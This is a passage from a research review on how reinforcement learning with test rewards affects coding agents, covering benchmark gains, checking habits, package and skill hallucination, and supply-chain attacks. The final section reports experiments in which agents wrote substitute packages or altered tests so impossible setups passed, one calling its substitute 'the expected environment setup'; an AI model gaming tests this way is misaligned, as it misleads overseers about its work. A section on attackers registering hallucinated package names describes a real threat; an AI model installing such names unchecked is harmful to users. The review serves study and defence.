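Terminal tasks had only the first part. The table shows the share of tasks solved on six outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Main difference from training |
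|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | Same format |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | Larger features |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | New harness |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Harder tasks and internet access |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | As for Terminal-Bench 3 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | Builds lasting hours, new harness |

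The last gain, 20 points, comes from the model solving five long builds instead of one, which could be chance. The overall improvement is statistically significant, even counting only the benchmarks released after the researchers collected their training tasks. But each in-house score comes from a single run, and Terminal-Bench 4 is largely a revision of Terminal-Bench 3.

Mehta and colleagues compared runs by the two models on the same tasks, concentrating on tasks that only the trained model solved. They describe four changes:

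| Before training | After training |
|---|---|
| Built most of a feature but dropped a requirement | Carried every requirement through to a final review |
| Tested the cases its own code was designed for | Derived tests from the specification |
| Broke existing behaviour while adding the new feature | Noted before editing what had to stay the same |
| Checked its result against an unverified assumption | Built an independent check |

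In one task, a program had to accept default values in both named and anonymous functions. The untrained model handled only anonymous functions and tested only those, so all its tests passed. The trained model started with the specification's example of a named function. Another task asked for a decompressor but supplied no reference program, so the trained model first wrote a compressor to produce test files.

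### Knowing more or checking more

Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned a way of finishing work rather than knowledge of the subject. Their examples support this, but they chose them from tasks the model solved only after training, so the examples can't show how often each habit appeared or how many of the gains it explains. The untrained model's results on DeepSWE offer broader support. In half of its failed attempts, its code passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested change, so the model often knew enough to build most of the feature.

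*LEGO-RL* (2026) counted habits automatically in 420 runs from the start and 420 from the end of reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

| Habit | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file it edited | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Average number of files explored before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |

The agent also became more consistent. The share of tasks it solved in all eight attempts rose by 11.1 percentage points, while the share it solved at least once rose by 4.7. This is consistent with the agent making better use of skills it already had, though it doesn't prove that checking caused the improvement.

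*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) also reports more exploration and self-correction on held-out tasks after reinforcement learning. *CodeMidas* (2026) found more exploration on three outside benchmarks, but the variety of checks the agent ran did not rise consistently. More checking does not necessarily mean longer runs. After training, the Kimi model's median run on DeepSWE fell from 150 steps to 98.

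If training mainly taught facts about particular projects, models should improve more on the projects used in training. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) found that its reinforcement learning stage produced gains of 7.7 points on new issues in familiar projects and 7.8 points in unfamiliar ones. That stage rewarded the agent's own verification as well as correctness. When only correctness was rewarded, the precision of that verification rose only from 26.8% to 28.5%, compared with 41.7% under the full method. An execution-based reward may therefore make an agent check more often without making its checks much better.

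Working habits can also come from training outside programming. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a model that, after training on office tasks, also set goals and verified its work differently in software projects. Mehta and colleagues report that its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, although the training included no software tasks.

The rare-language results need another explanation, because those models could not check anything when tested. Training must have improved what they wrote unaided, either by making them use known functions more reliably or by teaching them new ones.

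### How checking could reduce invented names

An agent working in an unfamiliar project might write `settings.load_yaml(path)` when the method is actually called `from_file`. Searching the project for the definition would reveal the right name, and running the line would at least show that `load_yaml` doesn't exist. Either way, the agent can correct the call even if it never learned the name in training.

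If 20% of an agent's first drafts contain an invented name and the agent finds and fixes half of those drafts, 10% of its final programs still contain one. If training raises the share it fixes to 90%, only 2% of its final programs contain one, even though its first drafts are no better than before.

The benefit disappears when the model answers in a chat without tools or documentation, and the rate returns to 20%. If the agent can't run the code, for instance because the code needs a missing device or a password for an online service, it can still read the library's source if that is available. An agent that tests more of the specification should also find invented names in more of its code.

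A model's habit of looking things up may carry over to new languages more easily than the names it has learned. *Scrouting* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find the files relevant to a task. The model did at least as well in six languages absent from its training as in three it was trained on. But this skill did not come from test rewards, and an attempt to improve it with GRPO had no effect.

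None of the agent studies counted invented names. Outside those studies, *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) counted classes and functions that appeared in a model's translations of building regulations but not in the reference answers. The average fell from 21.6 per output after supervised fine-tuning to 18.6 after GRPO. These counts can include real functions that the answer didn't need.

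Researchers could test whether training improves a model's knowledge or its checking by looking up every name in an agent's first draft and final program, both before and after training. Fewer invented names in the first drafts would mean that the model itself had improved, while a drop only in the final programs would suggest better checking. Repeating the test with search and code execution switched off would show how much of the improvement remains without those tools.

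## Comparisons of released models

To isolate the effect of training on test results, researchers need two versions of a model that differ only in that training. Released models also differ in size, age, data and other training stages, so comparing them can only suggest a cause. However, researchers did count hallucinated code in these comparisons, which they did not do in most of the training experiments.

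### A benchmark of requests to refuse

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan gave 270 unsatisfiable requests to 17 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The requests cover six programming languages and fall into three groups:

- *Theoretical impossibilities.* One request asks for an exact count of the distinct items in a stream, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are.
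- *Plausible names of things that don't exist.* These are mostly packages, but also header files, compiler flags and protocols.
- *Typos and other traps*, such as a misspelt package name or a JavaScript library requested in Python. Here the model can often correct the mistake instead of refusing.

The researchers also wrote 91 solvable controls by making small changes to these requests, such as replacing an invented package with a real one. A model that refuses everything would fail the controls.

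Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers using a note on why each request could not be satisfied. If a model pointed out the problem but wrote the code anyway, the answer counted as a hallucination. The judge agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 answers. That figure may be slightly too high, because one researcher assigned the labels and reconsidered them wherever the judge disagreed.

Across all models, 54% of answers to the unsatisfiable requests were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. Most of the rest were sound answers, such as code with the typo corrected. Only one of 1,547 answers to the controls was a needless refusal, so the models could probably refuse far more often before refusals became a nuisance.

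| Model | Type | Hallucinations | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 428B | Reasoning | 23% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | Code | 27% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | General | 29% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Code | 37% | 48% |
| gpt-oss 120B | Reasoning | 46% | 36% |
| gpt-oss 20B | Reasoning | 46% | 39% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 230B | Reasoning | 51% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 671B | General | 53% | 31% |
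| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Code | 56% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | Reasoning | 68% | 14% |
| DeepCoder 14B | Reasoning | 74% | 13% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Code | 90% | 3% |

DeepCoder, which was trained on test results, hallucinated twice as often as Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. But DeepCoder is also less than half the size, reasons in text before answering and started from a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The benchmark did not include that starting model. The 32B model from the same series hallucinated on 68% of requests (95% interval 63% to 73%). This overlaps DeepCoder's interval of 69% to 79%, so DeepCoder may have had most of this tendency before it was trained on test results.

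No other pair of models isolates the effect of the reward either. Qwen3-Coder-Next hallucinated half as often as Qwen3-Coder 30B, but it is newer and has more parameters. The two gpt-oss models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so comparing them can indicate the effect of size but not of the reward. Precision also varies, because the researchers compressed the weights of every model up to 32B to four bits and ran the larger ones at full precision.

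The study lists each model's size, type and year but not how its developers used test results. Developers may also have used test rewards to train a model labelled "code", so it can't serve as a control. Running DeepCoder and its starting model on the same requests would be a much better comparison.

MiniMax-M3 had a low hallucination rate, but on 28 of the 361 requests, including 8 controls, it used its whole budget of 16,384 tokens on reasoning and gave no answer. With eight times the budget, it finished 23 of the 28. Counting only finished answers would lower its hallucination rate by about five percentage points.

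### Larger models and nonexistent names

The larger models were much better at recognizing theoretical limits but only somewhat better at recognizing invented names.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent names | Invented npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

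npm is the main registry of JavaScript packages, and crates are Rust's packages. The last column rests on 22 requests, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, hallucinated on all of them. So did gpt-oss 120B, while MiniMax-M3 did so on half.

A likely reason is that famous impossibility results appear in textbooks and papers, but hardly any text mentions that a particular package was never published. To refuse a request involving such a package, a model must have learned the registry's contents well enough to detect that the name is missing.

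Models hallucinated less often when a package name looked wrong. They did so on 14% of requests with a misspelt package name, compared with 94% of those with a plausible but nonexistent npm package. The wording of the request also seemed to matter. The rate was 64% when the request asked for an example for internal documentation and 43% when it came from someone learning the language. But each request had only one wording, so part of this gap may come from other differences between the requests.

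In 19% of hallucinations, the model warned that something might not exist or might be impossible but still wrote the code. This resembles the maths experiments, in which Qwen3-4B noticed missing facts but often answered anyway. The judge was less reliable at labelling the model's behaviour, agreeing with humans in only 67% of cases.

### Failures that running the code would reveal

The most important result for training on tests is the earliest stage at which a programmer's tools would catch each hallucination. Dasu and colleagues had the judge sort the hallucinations by this stage, and its labels matched human labels in 29 of 30 cases.

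| Hallucinations on | Fails at install, import or call | Runs, but a claim about it is false | Does not parse, or contains no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | 4% | 80% | 16% |
| Plausible nonexistent names | 77% | 18% | 4% |
| All requests, including controls | 47% | 43% | 10% |

Ordinary tests can catch an invented import or call if they run the line that contains it, but they would miss most false claims about the code. Suppose a model is asked to count distinct items in a fixed amount of memory. It writes a program that stores every distinct item in a set, and adds a comment saying that memory use is constant. The program returns the right count on every input, so it passes any test that compares outputs. Only a test with a very large input and a memory limit would show that the comment is false.

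An execution-based reward may therefore favour false claims over crashes. To check this, researchers could compare the shares in the table before and after training, since the share of hallucinations that run might rise even as the total falls. The study found that the split did not change with model size, but it did not compare training methods.

The 43% figure is probably too high for everyday programming. Theoretical impossibilities made up 118 of the 270 requests, and few programmers ask for them that often. But even when a request named something nonexistent, 18% of the hallucinations would run. In those cases the model gave the fictional name to ordinary code that used real packages, so checking the imports would not reveal the problem.

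### How often models invent packages unprompted

The benchmark put the false names in the requests, but models invent packages much less often when they have to come up with the names themselves. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models without tools on about 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions each and checked the packages they named against the live registries. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of package mentions were invented.

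In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) studied eight small open models in four languages. They asked the models to list useful packages instead of writing a program, so the two studies are only roughly comparable. The table shows the share of named packages that were invented, with three of the eight small models as examples.

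| Model | Study | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Churilov | 4.4% | 2.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Churilov | 5.1% | 1.7% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Churilov | 5.5% | 2.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Churilov | 5.6% | 2.7% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Churilov | 6.0% | 2.7% | not tested | not tested |
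| Mistral 7B | Djire and colleagues | 12.4% | 7.6% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Djire and colleagues | 24.5% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Djire and colleagues | 35.1% | 40.4% | 49.0% | 63.1% |

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may have lower rates. But the trend up to spring 2026 gives little reason to expect that better programming ability alone will solve the problem. Churilov reused the questions from a study of 2024 models by Joseph Spracklen and co-workers, in which commercial models invented 5.2% of packages on average and the best model invented 3.59%. The best newer model did no better, at 3.63%. Open models have improved, from an average of 21.7% in 2024 to 4.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model Churilov tested.

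The rates also vary considerably with how researchers count. In Python, the name in an import line can differ from the package's published name, as when `import skimage` loads scikit-image. Churilov had first counted such imports as inventions, and correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Djire and colleagues found that counting Python's built-in modules as inventions would have raised their models' average rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

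The Rust figures need the most caution. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports that 22.23% of the crates named by six models were invented, from 16.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90% for Claude 4 Opus. But about 45% of the names counted as invented were real modules, mostly from Rust's standard library, that the code referred to incorrectly. Leaving them out would lower the overall rate to about 12%. The true rate may be lower still, because five of the ten most frequent "invented" names, including `tu32` and `thashset`, are ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" in front, which looks like an error in extracting the names.

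In *Importing Phantoms* (2025), Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the HumanEval coding test invented fewer packages, but models specialized in code invented more than general ones. The code models invented packages in 30% of Python answers, compared with 15% for the general models. Model size may explain both results. Five of the six code models had at most 15 billion parameters, while three of the five general models had 70 billion or more.

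### When someone registers an invented name

An invented package name normally causes only a failed installation, but an attacker can publish harmful code under that name. Anyone with an email address can publish on npm or on PyPI, the Python registry, and neither reviews first uploads. A programmer who then runs the install command the model suggested downloads the attacker's code, which can run during installation. Rust offers slightly more protection, because a crate named in the source code is not downloaded unless the programmer also lists it in the project's dependency file.

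Models are attractive targets for attackers because different models invent the same package names. All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so a harmful package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Registrations of invented names still seem to be rare. Of 2,282 invented names, someone registered 25 within about six months, and one of those packages carried malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

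A program that imports an invented package crashes and earns no reward until someone registers a package under that name. The import then succeeds, and if the registered package is harmful but provides the expected functions, the program may pass its tests. Running the code is then no longer a safe way to check it, because the harm may occur before the first test begins.

Checking that a name exists has the same weakness. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined 823 package suggestions from coding models running on local computers, and its classifier flagged 179 as hallucinated. Half of the flagged names did not exist on PyPI. The other half did, but the information published with them looked suspicious, which does not prove that they were harmful. A registered package can also be the wrong one. In a case from Dasu and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files, but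 that package is an unrelated machine learning tool from 2015.

### Agents that can look names up

Churilov's rates are for answers written without tools. Agents can query a registry before they suggest a package. The security company TrendAI reports in *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages* that agents such as Claude Code and Codex, when combined with live checks, invent fewer dependencies but still invent some.

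A tool helps prevent invented names only if it can check whether they exist. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, asked 12 systems to recommend skills, small sets of instructions that an agent can download for a particular task. Eleven of the systems could search the web, but an average of 36.0% of the distinct names from standalone models and 36.9% of those from agents were invented. The invented names often borrowed from real tools or common phrases, so a search returned many results without showing that a skill of that name existed.

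Giving the models entries from the skill registries worked much better, lowering the average rate from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even the best system with this kind of defence named the right skill only about one time in six. These rates are weak evidence about established packages, because the standard for skills appeared only in December 2025, after most of the models' training data ended.

Agents don't always look a name up before using it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues found in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) that commercial coding assistants sometimes made up the address of a software project and downloaded whatever someone had published there. Documentation can mislead them too. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (2026) reports that researchers found unclaimed names in files that 120 domains publish for AI systems to read.

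An agent that can run code may also hide a missing package. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Robin Matter asked agents to set up software projects that needed a package from a server they couldn't use. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute package or changed the tests. Each condition in the table had 16 runs.

| Instructions and tools | Qwen3.5-Plus: runs that cheated | GPT-5.6 Luna: runs that cheated |
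|---|---|---|
| Set up the project so that its tests pass | 16 | 16 |
| The same, with a tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool and a general policy against gaming tests | 16 | 5 |
| Reporting tool and a policy that also bans substitute packages | 2 | 0 |
| Ban in the main prompt, and a report ends the run | 0 | 0 |

Both models set up a similar project in every run when its dependencies were available. On the impossible projects, any test would have revealed the failure, but the models wrote code that passed. In an earlier experiment, one agent considered the rule against substitutes, then wrote a substitute anyway and described it as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

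These experiments suggest that instructions stressing the tests can keep models cheating, but they do not show whether rewards for passing tests taught the models to cheat. Matter also tried the most effective remedy, the reporting tool, on Qwen3.5-Plus in Repo2Run, an existing setup system that reminds the agent after every step to get the tests to pass. The model still cheated in 13 of 16 runs. It cheated in none after Matter removed the reminder and replaced the system's prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests.
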